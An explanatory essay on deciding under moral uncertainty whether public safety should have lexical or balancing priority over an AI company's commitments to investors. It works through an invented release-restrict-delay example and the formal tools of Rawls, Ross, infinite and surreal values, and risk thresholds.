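# Lexical or balancing priority for public safety: how to decide under moral uncertainty

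## Two ways to rank public safety against duties to investors

Lexical priority and balancing are two rules for settling conflicts between moral duties. Under lexical priority, one duty always comes first, and the other matters only when the options satisfy the first equally well. Under balancing, each duty has a weight, and either can outweigh the other if enough is at stake. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and people who have to act must choose before that disagreement is settled. The study of moral uncertainty is about how someone should choose while unsure which moral theory is true.

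A company that develops advanced AI has a duty not to impose a risk of grave harm on the public (the non-endangerment duty). It has also taken investors' money after making commitments about products, revenue and timing, and people who relied on those commitments have a fair complaint if the company breaks them. The two duties often require the same thing, since a product that hurts people is also bad for business. They conflict when a model would sell well today but might be dangerous, and finding out would take months more testing.

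Several companies are now in roughly this position. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all name humanity as the beneficiary. OpenAI's includes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, a phrase that company lawyers normally use only for shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law also consider a stated public benefit and the people its conduct affects. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes itself as "required to balance" these interests with its stockholders' financial interests.

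That sale raised $81.3 billion in November 2026. Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) think the demands of being a public company may cloud decisions that hurt the share price, and their example is delaying a risky model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered such worries on the day of the listing. Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Taken literally, the pledge and the filing express different moral theories. The filing speaks of balancing, while on the pledge no sum of money buys an earlier release. (The priority rules that AI companies have adopted get a section of their own later.)

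### The lexical theory

The term "lexical" comes from the way dictionaries order words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because *a* comes before *b*, and later letters matter only when the first letters are the same. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, orders principles of justice the same way. A society must satisfy the first principle before it moves on to the second, and the earlier principle holds "without exception". Rawls puts equal liberty first and the principle governing economic and social inequalities second.

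A lexical theory ranks the AI company's options first by how well they avoid endangering the public, and uses commitments to investors only to break ties. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes such theories as giving some reasons infinitely greater weight than others. Infinite weights are awkward to calculate with, so lexical theories are hard to treat numerically, a difficulty discussed in the next section.

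The view is appealing in extreme cases. In an example from *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), a person's life should come before the trivial pleasures of others, no matter how many people would enjoy them. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies the same idea to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. An AI model that could help someone kill thousands of people is a fairly similar case.

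Refusing to trade safety against other duties can mean giving up a large benefit to avoid a tiny risk, however. Suppose a launch would let the company keep every promise it ever made to investors, but would add a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The lexical theory forbids the launch if any option without that extra risk is available. Cooter (1989), in *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics*, observes that studies of consumer demand never find preferences with this structure. People may well treat duties differently from purchases, but the observation suggests how unusual the structure is. Rawls conceded that a lexical order "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment" and that in general it "cannot be strictly correct", but defended it as an approximation that works under special conditions.

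One of those conditions is that the first principle must make definite demands that people can fulfil. Otherwise, as Rawls points out, they never get to the second. Equal liberty might meet this condition, but a principle of maximising total welfare would not, because there is always more welfare to produce, and the principles ranked below it would never apply. "Endanger the public as little as possible" looks more like the welfare principle. A company can nearly always find a slightly safer plan, and two plans seldom carry exactly the same risk, so the ties in which it would consider investors' interests may hardly ever occur.

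### The balancing theory

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross set out the classic balancing theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he recognised five basic duties. Two of them fit the AI company closely: non-maleficence, the duty not to harm others, and fidelity, the duty to keep promises. Ross called these duties *prima facie*, meaning that each counts for or against an act without settling the matter. What someone ought to do depends on weighing all of them together.

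Ross arrived at this view partly by rejecting exceptionless rules. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, but Ross thought it plainly permissible to lie to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Ross also considered non-maleficence and fidelity each weightier than the duty to do good in general. This does not settle how the two compare with each other, which the AI company needs to know.

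In this report, a balancing theory gives each duty a finite weight, so that enough of one can outweigh the other. The non-endangerment duty may be far heavier than the duty to investors, but balancing still has an uncomfortable case of its own. If the commitments to investors are large enough, any balancing theory that sets no limit on their total weight will approve of a risk that nobody would want to defend to the people exposed to it.

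### The release example

A small invented case will serve for comparing the methods. The numbers describe no real model or company. A company has finished a powerful model and has three options:

- **Release** puts the model on general sale now.
- **Restrict** sells it only to customers whom the company has vetted.
- **Delay** holds it back for further testing.

Each option carries some probability of a mass-casualty event, in which the model helps cause many deaths. Each also fulfils some share of the company's commitments to investors, scored from 0 (none) to 10 (all).

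The balancing theory in the example starts with the points for investor commitments and subtracts half a point for every 1-in-1,000 increase in risk.

| Option | Risk of a mass-casualty event | Investor commitments honoured | Place on the lexical theory | Score on the balancing theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 in 1,000 | 10 points | third | 10 − (0.5 × 5) = 7.5 |
| Restrict | 1 in 1,000 | 7 points | second | 7 − (0.5 × 1) = 6.5 |
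| Delay | 0 | 0 points | first | 0 − (0.5 × 0) = 0 |

Under the lexical theory, the options rank in the order Delay, Restrict, Release. The investor column doesn't affect this ranking because no two options carry the same risk. The balancing theory reverses the order.

Two of the figures are simplified to make the conflict clear. Delay is given a risk of zero, although thieves can steal an unreleased model from a company's servers. Delay is also treated as honouring none of the commitments, although a company that had warned its investors about possible delays would arguably break fewer promises by delaying.

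### Lexical ranking and absolute prohibition

The lexical theory compares options with one another, whereas an absolute prohibition on endangering the public sorts them one at a time into allowed and forbidden. Some philosophers, including Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, have held that certain moral constraints are absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines such constraints as ones that people ought never to violate, "no matter the consequences".

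In the release example, an absolute prohibition on endangering the public and the lexical theory both lead to Delay, but they can differ when the options change. If a court ordered the company to supply the model to somebody, Delay would be unavailable. The prohibition would then forbid both Release and Restrict, with no way to choose between them. The lexical theory would still select Restrict, because its risk is 1 in 1,000 rather than 5 in 1,000. The two views also differ if Delay is available and the company has a fourth option, which is to hold the new model and license an older, harmless one, at no risk and with 3 points of investor commitments honoured. The prohibition allows both this option and Delay. The lexical theory ranks licensing the older model higher, because both options carry zero risk and licensing honours more of the commitments to investors.

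The prohibition has another problem, also described in the same encyclopedia entry. Nearly everything people do carries some remote chance of killing an innocent person, so a ban on all such risk would forbid even driving a friend to the airport, which is permissible. The lexical theory never forbids every option, because at least one is always best or tied for best. A later section discusses whether it has a problem nearly as bad.

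### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morality

The company in the example can be unsure about two different things. The first is how dangerous the model is, which is a question of fact. Testers can attack the model, outside experts can estimate what a malicious user would gain from it, and the estimates will change as results come in. The "5 in 1,000" in the table is a probability, so it already expresses this kind of uncertainty.

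New facts can change what a theory recommends. Suppose further tests raised the risk of Release from 5 to 8 in 1,000. Its balancing score would fall to 6, below the 6.5 for Restrict, and a firm believer in the balancing theory would switch. Suppose instead that the tests lowered the risk to zero. Release would then tie with Delay on safety and beat it on investor commitments, so both theories would favour Release.

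But no test of the model will show whether safety has lexical priority. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know everything about how the tax would affect people alive now and people in the future, but they still do not know how to weigh one group against the other. Moral uncertainty is this uncertainty about what matters and how much, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. The release example treats the risk figures as agreed to focus on moral uncertainty.

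A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0% to 100%. In the example, the decision-maker has a credence of 10% in the lexical theory and 90% in the balancing theory. Nobody's moral beliefs are that exact, but MacAskill and colleagues say their arguments would still hold with vaguer credences.

*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the moral reasons for an option, according to a given theory. A theory may only rank options by choiceworthiness, as the lexical theory has done so far, or it may also specify how far apart they are, as the balancing theory does. The balancing theory puts Restrict 6.5 points above Delay and Release 1 point above Restrict, so the first gap is 6.5 times the second. The zero point is arbitrary, however, so adding 100 to all three scores would not change the theory.

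MacAskill and colleagues count an option as wrong, according to a theory, if the theory contains a more choiceworthy one. So Release is wrong if the lexical theory is true, Delay is wrong if the balancing theory is true, and Restrict is wrong either way because it ranks second under both. The Jansenists, a strict party among seventeenth-century Catholic theologians, taught that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their rule would forbid all of the company's options, since each one might be wrong.

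Restrict may still be the right choice. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will help somewhat. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the complaint completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would do better. Jill is uncertain about facts, but one of the main differences between the methods in later sections is whether they apply the same reasoning to uncertainty about morality, which could make it right for a company to choose an option that neither theory ranks first.

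### How much depends on the balancing weight

The figure of half a point per 1 in 1,000 of risk was a choice, and the balancing theory's advice depends heavily on it. Call it *w*, the balancing weight. The scores then become:

- Release: 10 − 5*w*
- Restrict: 7 − *w*
- Delay: 0

Release beats Restrict when 10 − 5*w* is greater than 7 − *w*, which happens when *w* is below 0.75. Restrict beats Delay when *w* is below 7. As *w* rises past 2, Release drops from second to third, behind Delay, but Restrict stays first.

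| Balancing weight *w* | Ranking on the balancing theory | Same best option as the lexical theory? |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | Release, Restrict, Delay | no |
| 0.75 to 2 | Restrict, Release, Delay | no |
| 2 to 7 | Restrict, Delay, Release | no |
| above 7 | Delay, Restrict, Release | yes |

So the two theories conflict over the best option only when *w* is below 7. Above 7, their whole rankings are the same, and someone unsure which theory is right can delay.

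It is easier to judge *w* as a comparison between outcomes. At half a point per 1 in 1,000, a mass-casualty event that was certain to happen would subtract 500 points, while keeping every commitment to investors adds 10. The balancing theory in the example therefore treats the event as 50 times as bad as breaking all of the company's promises to its investors, and would permit a risk of up to 2% in order to keep them all rather than none. At *w* = 7, the event is 700 times as bad.

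The weight in the example is low. Many people who believe in balancing would say that a disaster with thousands of dead is far more than 700 times as bad as one company letting down its shareholders, and in this case they would side with the lexical theorist. The example keeps *w* at 0.5 because a higher weight could remove the disagreement that the methods have to handle. In practice, a company torn between the two theories should first ask what weight it believes in, because it may have no dilemma.

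The two theories can agree on one case and still disagree on others. When *w* is 8, both favour Delay. But if Restrict honoured 9 points of investor commitments instead of 7, its score would rise to 9 − 8 = 1, which beats Delay, and the balancing theorist would switch to Restrict. The lexical theorist would still choose Delay, whatever the investor points were.

Rawls thought that balancing theories were weakest in their choice of weights. Two people can accept the same principles, weigh them differently, and end up with different conceptions of justice. If nobody can give ethical grounds for one weighting over another, in Rawls's words, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". He called a conception that leaves its weights to intuition "half a conception". The cover of Anthropic's filing similarly lists the interests that the company must balance without giving their relative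 weights. Experts told the Associated Press that the company's governance arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

Doubt about *w* is moral uncertainty too, since no test of the model would settle it. A real decision-maker with 90% credence in balancing would probably spread that credence over several weights, some of them above 7. In the release example, the full 90% is on a single theory with *w* at 0.5.

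## How a lexical theory can be expressed in numbers

The balancing theory gives Release 7.5 points, Restrict 6.5 and Delay 0. So far the lexical theory only ranks them, with Delay first, Restrict second and Release third. A ranking is enough for some methods of deciding under moral uncertainty, but others add and multiply, so they require the lexical theory to be expressed in numbers. Ideally, each possible outcome would get a score such that the option with the highest average score is always the one the lexical theory ranks first, but no scores that are ordinary numbers can do this.

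### The continuity axiom

Averaging scores is the core of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone's preferences fit this pattern if they satisfy a few axioms. The preferences must cover every pair of options and must not be circular. Mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, must not change which is preferred. The remaining axiom is continuity, which a lexical theory violates.

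Continuity concerns any three outcomes, one good, one middling and one bad. It requires that some gamble between the good outcome and the bad one is exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain. In effect, as Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains, changing the odds can bridge any difference in value. The release example contains three suitable outcomes:

- **Good:** the model is on general sale, the company keeps all its commitments (10 points), and nobody gets hurt.
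- **Middling:** the model stays in the laboratory, the company keeps none of its commitments (0 points), and nobody gets hurt.
- **Bad:** the model is on general sale, the company keeps all its commitments, and a mass-casualty event happens.

Both theories rank the outcomes in this order. A gamble can lead to the bad outcome with probability *r* and otherwise to the good one, as Release does with *r* at 0.5%. On the balancing theory, the gamble scores 10 − 500*r*. When *r* is 2%, the score is zero and the gamble is exactly as good as the middling outcome, so the balancing theory satisfies continuity.

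On the lexical theory, no value of *r* makes the gamble and the middling outcome equally good. If *r* is even slightly above zero, the gamble is worse because it endangers the public. If *r* is zero, the gamble is better because it is certain to produce the good outcome.

This is why no finite penalty for the event can work. If the event subtracts *L* points, the gamble scores 10 − *rL*, which is above zero whenever *r* is less than 10/*L*. A bigger penalty shrinks the range of risks at which the gamble wrongly scores above zero, but cannot eliminate it.

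Even without averages, we can't give each option a single number, with higher numbers for better options, if the numbers have to cover every possible level of risk. Options with the same risk can still differ in investor points, so each level of risk needs its own stretch of the number line, above the stretches for all higher risks. Each stretch contains at least one fraction that no other stretch contains. But there are more possible levels of risk than there are fractions, so there can't be a stretch for every level. This problem doesn't arise with only three options, which can always be numbered in order.

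Breaking continuity is not obviously irrational. Smith points out that many people would never accept any risk of something terrible, however small, for a minor benefit. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason to look for a substitute for ordinary utilities, and philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several.

### Infinite values

Many philosophers make the event infinitely bad. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes this as a common assumption, and cites Huemer's paper and *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (Colyvan, Cox and Steele, 2010) as examples. The scores become:

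- Release: 10 − (0.005 × ∞) = −∞
- Restrict: 7 − (0.001 × ∞) = −∞
- Delay: 0

Delay comes first, and no number of investor points can change that. But Release now ties with Restrict, although it is five times as dangerous. If a court ruled out Delay, the company could pick either. Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing between three medicines that cure a deadly disease. The chances of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. With infinite values, all three medicines are equally good.

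A disaster that is certain also scores the same as a remote chance of one, and two disasters score the same as one. Investors' interests can no longer break ties between equally risky options. If Restrict honoured 9 points of commitments at the same risk, the lexical theory would rank it higher than before, but its score would still be −∞.

The arithmetic fails if a choice could lead to either an infinite gain or an infinite loss. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) compare a 90% chance of an infinite gain and a 10% chance of an infinite loss with the same bet at reversed odds. The first bet is clearly better, but the expected value of each is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. A company would have this problem if its model might either cause or prevent a mass-casualty event, and the company counted these outcomes as an infinite loss and an infinite gain.

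### Pairs of numbers

If preferences break continuity but satisfy the other axioms, a list of numbers for each outcome can represent them. Melvin Hausner made the first systematic study of such utilities in 1954. The lists rank in dictionary order, and the release example needs only two entries, one for safety and one for investors. Each mass-casualty event puts −1 in the safety entry. Averaging each entry separately gives:

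- Release: (−0.005, 10)
- Restrict: (−0.001, 7)
- Delay: (0, 0)

The safety entries alone rank Delay above Restrict and Restrict above Release. Two events would count as −2, and when options have equal risk, the investor entry determines the ranking. Pairs therefore preserve all the features of the lexical theory that are lost with infinite values.

Lee-Stronach shows the difference with an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for driverless cars. Raising it would please passengers but might kill more pedestrians. Both choices carry some risk of deaths, so with infinite values both score −∞. With pairs, raising the limit scores (−50, 1) and keeping it scores (−0.1, −1), so the official should keep it.

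These pairs represent the lexical theory accurately, but they provide no exchange rate between their entries. To average the lexical theory with the balancing theory, someone must decide which entry the balancing theory's 7.5 points for Release belong in, and neither theory settles that. The lexical ranking also doesn't determine the investor entries because, as Smith notes, adding a multiple of a higher entry to a lower one leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, adding 500 times the safety entry to the investor entry changes the pairs to (−0.005, 7.5), (−0.001, 6.5) and (0, 0). The investor entries are now the balancing theory's scores, but the ranking is still the lexical one.

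Someone also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* sets the higher entry to −1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson objects that a trivial difference can then have enormous consequences. If a mass-casualty event means at least 100 deaths, enough money could justify a risk of 99 deaths, but no amount could justify the same risk of 100. Stefánsson argues that a vague cut-off doesn't help, because it leads either to circular choices or to cases in which every option is forbidden. Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may be all-or-nothing, as Stefánsson grants, but a mass-casualty event is not. Smith's version gives every death its own −1, which removes the cut-off in the number of deaths, though someone must still decide which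 non-fatal injuries belong in the safety entry.

Utilities like these are called non-Archimedean, meaning that some values are so large that no number of smaller ones can add up to them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses them to design an AI agent that lets people switch it off. An instruction to shut down has lexical priority over the agent's task, so no amount of success at the task can justify disobeying it.

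### Surreal numbers

Surreal numbers put the same priority into a single number. The mathematician John Conway introduced them in the 1970s. They include all the ordinary numbers, infinite numbers such as ω (omega), and infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. The usual rules of arithmetic apply to all of them. Half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more, and ω − ω is zero. If the event costs ω points, the scores are:

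- Release: 10 − 0.005ω
- Restrict: 7 − 0.001ω
- Delay: 0

Restrict scores 0.004ω − 3 higher than Release, which is a positive difference because ω is infinite. The ranking matches the one from pairs, and investor points still break ties. We can also average these scores directly with the balancing theory's. But a tenth of ω is still infinite, so a 10% credence in the lexical theory would be enough to determine the result. A later section covers this problem, known as swamping.

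The surreal scores do not quite match the lexical theory. Chen and Rubio keep a form of continuity that allows infinitesimal probabilities, so a gamble with a risk of 10/ω ties with Delay. A gamble with a risk of 1/ω scores 10 − 1 = 9 and so ranks above Delay, although a strict lexical theory forbids it. Chen and Rubio acknowledge this limitation. It hardly matters in practice, because no safety test will ever yield a risk of 1/ω.

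The choice of infinite number could matter more. A penalty of ω² would rank the company's options in the same order as a penalty of ω, but it would outweigh any rival theory whose stakes were only ω. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples about rival gods, a god with 10% credence outweighs one with 50% because the less likely god offers a higher order of infinity.

### A bare ranking

The most cautious way to represent a lexical theory is to rank the options first, second and third. Scoring Delay, Restrict and Release as 3, 2 and 1 then conveys exactly as much as scoring them 900, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Lee-Stronach argues that, strictly speaking, a lexical theory is committed only to this order.

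A ranking is enough for voting methods such as the Borda rule, which award points for position, but not for averaging, which needs the size of the gaps between options. A ranking also leaves out the fact that Release is much more dangerous than Restrict, which most believers in the lexical theory would want to keep. The ranking would be the same if Release's risk were 1.1 in 1,000 instead of 5 in 1,000.

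A ranking of outcomes also does not determine how to rank gambles over them. Lee-Stronach points out in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a view about what to do when the results are certain entails nothing about what to do when they are risky. The release example avoids this gap only because its lexical theory ranks options directly by their risk.

### A very large finite weight

The remaining substitute is to keep ordinary numbers and make the balancing weight *w* very large. With *w* at 1,000, Release scores 10 − 5,000 = −4,990, Restrict scores 7 − 1,000 = −993, and Delay scores 0. This ranks the options in the right order, and every method can use the numbers.

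With any finite weight, a large enough benefit or a small enough risk can reverse the lexical ranking. If further testing cut the risk of Release to 1 in 200,000, Release would score 10 − 5 = 5 and beat Delay, but a lexical theorist would still choose Delay. In Chen and Rubio's religious example, Theresa has 60% credence in one god and 40% in another, and no sum of money would persuade her to follow the less likely one. But if salvation has any finite value *n*, a payment worth more than 0.2*n* should persuade her, and the closer her two credences, the smaller the payment needed.

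Within limits, a finite weight can copy the lexical theory exactly. Suppose investor commitments never exceed 10 points and testers report risks only in steps of 1 in a million. Any *w* above 10,000 then gives the lexical ranking in every case. That may be good enough for a real company, although a lexical theorist would object that the weight produces the right rankings for the wrong reason.

A related approach caps the total weight of the lesser duty. In Smith's example, each additional headache counts for less, so one is worth −1, two −1.5 and three −1.75, and no number of them reaches the −2 of a death. Smith objects that this values some people's wellbeing below others'. The priority also fails under risk, because a 10% chance of a death is worth −0.2, which is less bad than a single headache. The balancing theory in the release example already has this structure, because a certain disaster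 outweighs all the investor commitments together. It differs from the lexical theory only over risk. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach use ordinary expected utility theory to defend absolutist theories, provided there is a principled way to decide whether to judge risky acts singly or in sequence.

### Objections to the model and objections to the theory

Critics have argued that lexical theories give absurd advice because they make all risky options equally permissible. Lee-Stronach replies that the absurdity comes from using infinite values to represent the priority. A lexical theory need not specify how much more the higher duty matters, and pairs of numbers can express the same priority without the absurd result. Lee-Stronach's general claim is that moral theories "underdetermine" their formal representation, so an objection to one representation may not apply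 to the theory itself.

We can test whether an objection applies to a lexical theory or only to its numerical representation by changing the representation. The tie between Release and Restrict disappears when we do this. But the objection that a lexical theory gives up huge benefits to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk remains whether we use infinite values, pairs or surreal numbers. Lee-Stronach accepts that pairs do not solve this problem and proposes a separate solution, which the next section discusses.

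A repair needs a moral reason as well as tidy mathematics. Smith's reason for using pairs is that lesser harms count only after people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. Using surreal numbers instead suggests that a death is infinitely worse than a headache. The two approaches can rank the company's options identically but imply different reasons for putting safety first. Colyvan, Cox and Steele similarly ask whether a model that gets the right answers also captures a theory's motivation.

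Underdetermination helps to defend the lexical theory, but it makes deciding harder for someone who gives that theory a 10% credence. Weights of 8 and 1,000 both put the three options in lexical order, and the theory doesn't specify which to use. Yet if the two theories' points are comparable, averaging favours Restrict with a weight of 8 (5.75 points, against 3.75 for Release and 0 for Delay) and Delay with a weight of 1,000.

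Methods differ in how much they depend on expressing a lexical theory in numbers. Averaging needs a number for each option, on a scale shared with the other theory. Voting needs only a ranking. Nash bargaining multiplies each side's gain from a deal, so it needs the size of the gains.

| Representation | One number per option (averaging) | A ranking (voting) | Size of gains (bargaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
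| Infinite values | yes, but all risky options tie | partly, for the same reason | no, because ∞ − ∞ has no value |
| Pairs of numbers | no | yes | only with an added rule for multiplying pairs |
| Surreal numbers | yes | yes | yes, but gains in safety are infinite |
| Bare ranking | no | yes | no |
| Very large finite weight | yes | yes, if the weight is large enough for the options available | yes |

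## What a lexical rule forbids when every option carries some risk

The release example has so far treated Delay as free of risk, but any real delay would carry some. Suppose the chance of theft or of misuse by employees gives Delay a risk of 0.01%, compared with 0.1% for Restrict and 0.5% for Release. Under the balancing theory, Delay's score falls only slightly, from 0 to −0.05. The lexical theory still ranks Delay first because it is still the safest option. An absolute prohibition on endangering the public now forbids all three options.

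The lexical theory always permits the company at least one option, but that option may be ruinous. If erasing the model is safer than storing it, the company must erase it. If former employees could rebuild the model from memory, the company must spend whatever it takes to make that less likely. Investors' interests don't count as long as any safety can still be gained. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan as saying that people who live by such a rule have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

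### The problem of risk

According to Lee-Stronach, philosophers have worried about absolute rules and risk at least since Robert Nozick discussed rights in 1974. Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised the problem for absolute prohibitions, and Huemer extended it to all theories with a lexical ordering. The problem is what such a theory requires of someone who might breach the higher duty, here by causing a mass-casualty event.

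A theory could forbid any act with any chance of a breach, but that would rule out even the drive to the airport mentioned earlier. Huemer points out that whatever you do today might break a promise you have forgotten making, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid every act. Theories that rank options have a similar problem. If any chance counts, someone who thinks great art matters more than any amount of ordinary welfare would have to give all their donations to artists, because almost anybody has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if paid to try.

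Alternatively, a theory could forbid only acts that are certain to breach the higher duty. Since almost nothing is certain, that duty would almost never apply. The company could release a model with a 99.9% chance of causing a disaster if the commercial benefits were large enough.

Rewording the duty as a duty not to *impose a risk* of grave harm doesn't help. All three options breach that duty for certain unless some risks are too small to count, in which case someone has to decide how small a risk must be.

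### Setting a limit

The obvious compromise is to set a threshold for the probability of breaching a duty. An act that exceeds the threshold is wrong whatever its benefits, while other considerations can decide below it. The threshold can vary with the duty, so that it is lower for a rule against killing than for a rule against lying. Most of the debate about absolutism and risk concerns views of this kind.

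In the release example, the choice of limit settles everything. The table assumes that investors' interests decide between the options within the limit.

| Highest risk allowed | Options within the limit | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or more | Release, Restrict, Delay | Release |
| from 0.1% to just under 0.5% | Restrict, Delay | Restrict |
| from 0.01% to just under 0.1% | Delay | Delay |
| under 0.01% | none | none |

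If the risk limit is 1%, someone who gives safety lexical priority does exactly what the balancing theorist does. So a company that announces "safety first" has said very little about what it will do unless it also states its risk limit.

But why set the threshold at that number? Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how it could be entirely innocent to do something with a 27% chance of breaking a promise to a friend, and strictly forbidden at 28%. One could reply that speed limits are arbitrary too, and that a published limit lets outsiders check whether a company has kept to it. That is a good defence of a company policy, but a weaker defence of a moral theory on which no benefit could justify a risk just above the line, while ordinary benefits can justify one just below it.

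Lazar and Lee-Stronach's approach derives a limit on risk, rather than stipulating one, by capping the total value of the lesser considerations. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points in total, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing for certain is then always wrong, but a risk of killing of up to 10% can be acceptable if it saves enough people. The balancing theory's 2% maximum in the release example arises the same way. The explanation for the limit is only as good as the explanation for the weights behind it.

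### Small risks that add up

Suppose the company adopts a limit of 1%, and over two years it finishes three models, each with an independent 0.5% risk of causing a mass-casualty event. Each release is under the limit, but the chance that at least one of the three causes such an event is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.49%. So the limit seems to permit each release separately but not all three together.

In Smith and Jackson's example, two skiers are heading down a mountain, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier. You believe that killing a deliberate attacker is right and killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, but you can't tell whether either skier is innocent. If each has a probability *p* of being innocent, the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 2*p* − *p*², which can exceed the limit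 even when *p* does not. If you could hit both skiers with one bullet, it would be strange for that to be forbidden when using two bullets was allowed. The company could do the equivalent by launching all three models on the same morning as one product.

The principle at stake, which Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", is that if you may do A whether or not you do B, and B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. Lee-Stronach develops the objection into a proof that a theory that judges each act by its own risk, regardless of the alternatives, cannot meet four conditions together: give a verdict on every act, forbid some acts that are not certain to breach the rule, permit some risky acts, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. A theory that meets the first three fails the last because three small permitted risks can add up to the same risk as one forbidden act.

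The proof does not cover theories that compare the available options, such as the lexical theory. The lexical theory requires the company to take the safest option each time, which also gives the lowest total risk if the risks are independent. It therefore avoids the addition problem, but it makes the extreme demands described above, and adding a limit to soften them introduces the problem.

#### A running total

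The simplest fix is to treat the 1% limit as a budget for the whole series. After two releases the company has used 0.9975%, so it may then release only a model with a risk below about 1 in 40,000. Huemer objects to this kind of budget with the example of criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, over millions of trials they will almost certainly punish somebody innocent. The budget would therefore rule out any criminal justice system in a large society. If each juror has a personal budget instead, the proof needed to convict a defendant depends on which trials the jurors have served on before.

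The objection is weaker against an AI company, because a company can decide to release fewer models, while a society can't decide to stop holding criminal trials. But it is still awkward to settle whose risk budget it is. If each company has its own, a company could triple its budget by splitting into three. If all companies share one, the first to release models uses up the budget for the rest.

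#### A limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, because neither faces more than the permitted risk of wrongful death. This reply handles many cases where the risks fall on different people, but Huemer and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both note that it fails if several acts endanger the same person.

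A per-person limit gives far worse results for mass-casualty risks. If the event would kill 10,000 people at random from a world population of 8 billion, release gives each person a risk of about 1 in 160 million. Even a model that was certain to cause the event would give each person a risk of only 1 in 800,000, well within a 1% limit. Huemer's counterexample has the same structure. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent residents. A limit of 10% per person requires the soldier to destroy a city, because each resident's risk is only 10%. A per-person limit therefore cannot capture a duty to the public, whatever its merits in sniper cases.

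#### Weighing risks in proportion

Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that a duty should count in proportion to the probability that it is at stake. Halving the chance of a breach halves the strength of the reason against acting, and no probability has special importance. The balancing theory already treats risk this way when its weights are finite. Huemer recommends the same arithmetic, but as a reason to give up lexical priority. Tarsney thinks this approach also gives up most of what made theories with absolute duties distinctive.

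It doesn't remove the problem of repeated choices either, if the lesser duty has a maximum value. Suppose commitments to investors are worth at most 10 points, however many models the company sells. One release scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. Five releases score at most 10 − (5 × 2.5) = −2.5, which is worse than releasing nothing, although each would have been justified alone. Lazar accepts that moral philosophy needs a theory of choice over time. Lazar and Lee-Stronach have argued that whether to judge acts singly or together can depend on whether each is a necessary part of a series that is justified as a whole. If the company could keep its promises to investors only by releasing all five models, this would favour judging the five together.

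### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Lee-Stronach's solution to the problem of extreme demands keeps the pairs of numbers from the previous section but ignores sufficiently improbable outcomes. If a 0.5% risk is small enough to ignore, Release, Restrict and Delay all score zero for safety, so the choice between them depends on the entry for investors. Barrington lists Patrick Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), another reply to Smith and Jackson, among the works that defend absolute duties by ignoring small chances of breaching them.

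Barrington's objections to this strategy are the most damaging in the debate, because they don't depend on where the line goes.

One objection is that the advice depends on how the possibilities are described. In Barrington's example, two military commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both follow a rule that ignores possibilities with a probability below 0.3%. One stray missile would hit a building with 100 civilians in it. The other would hit one of two buildings, holding 99 and 101 civilians, with a 0.2% chance of each. The rule forbids the first commander to fire but permits the second, because each of the second commander's two possible disasters is improbable enough to ignore. An AI company could likewise divide a 0.5% risk into biological, chemical and cyber disasters until each fell below the threshold. Lazar makes the same objection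 with the example of a firefighter who subdivides the ways the weather might change.

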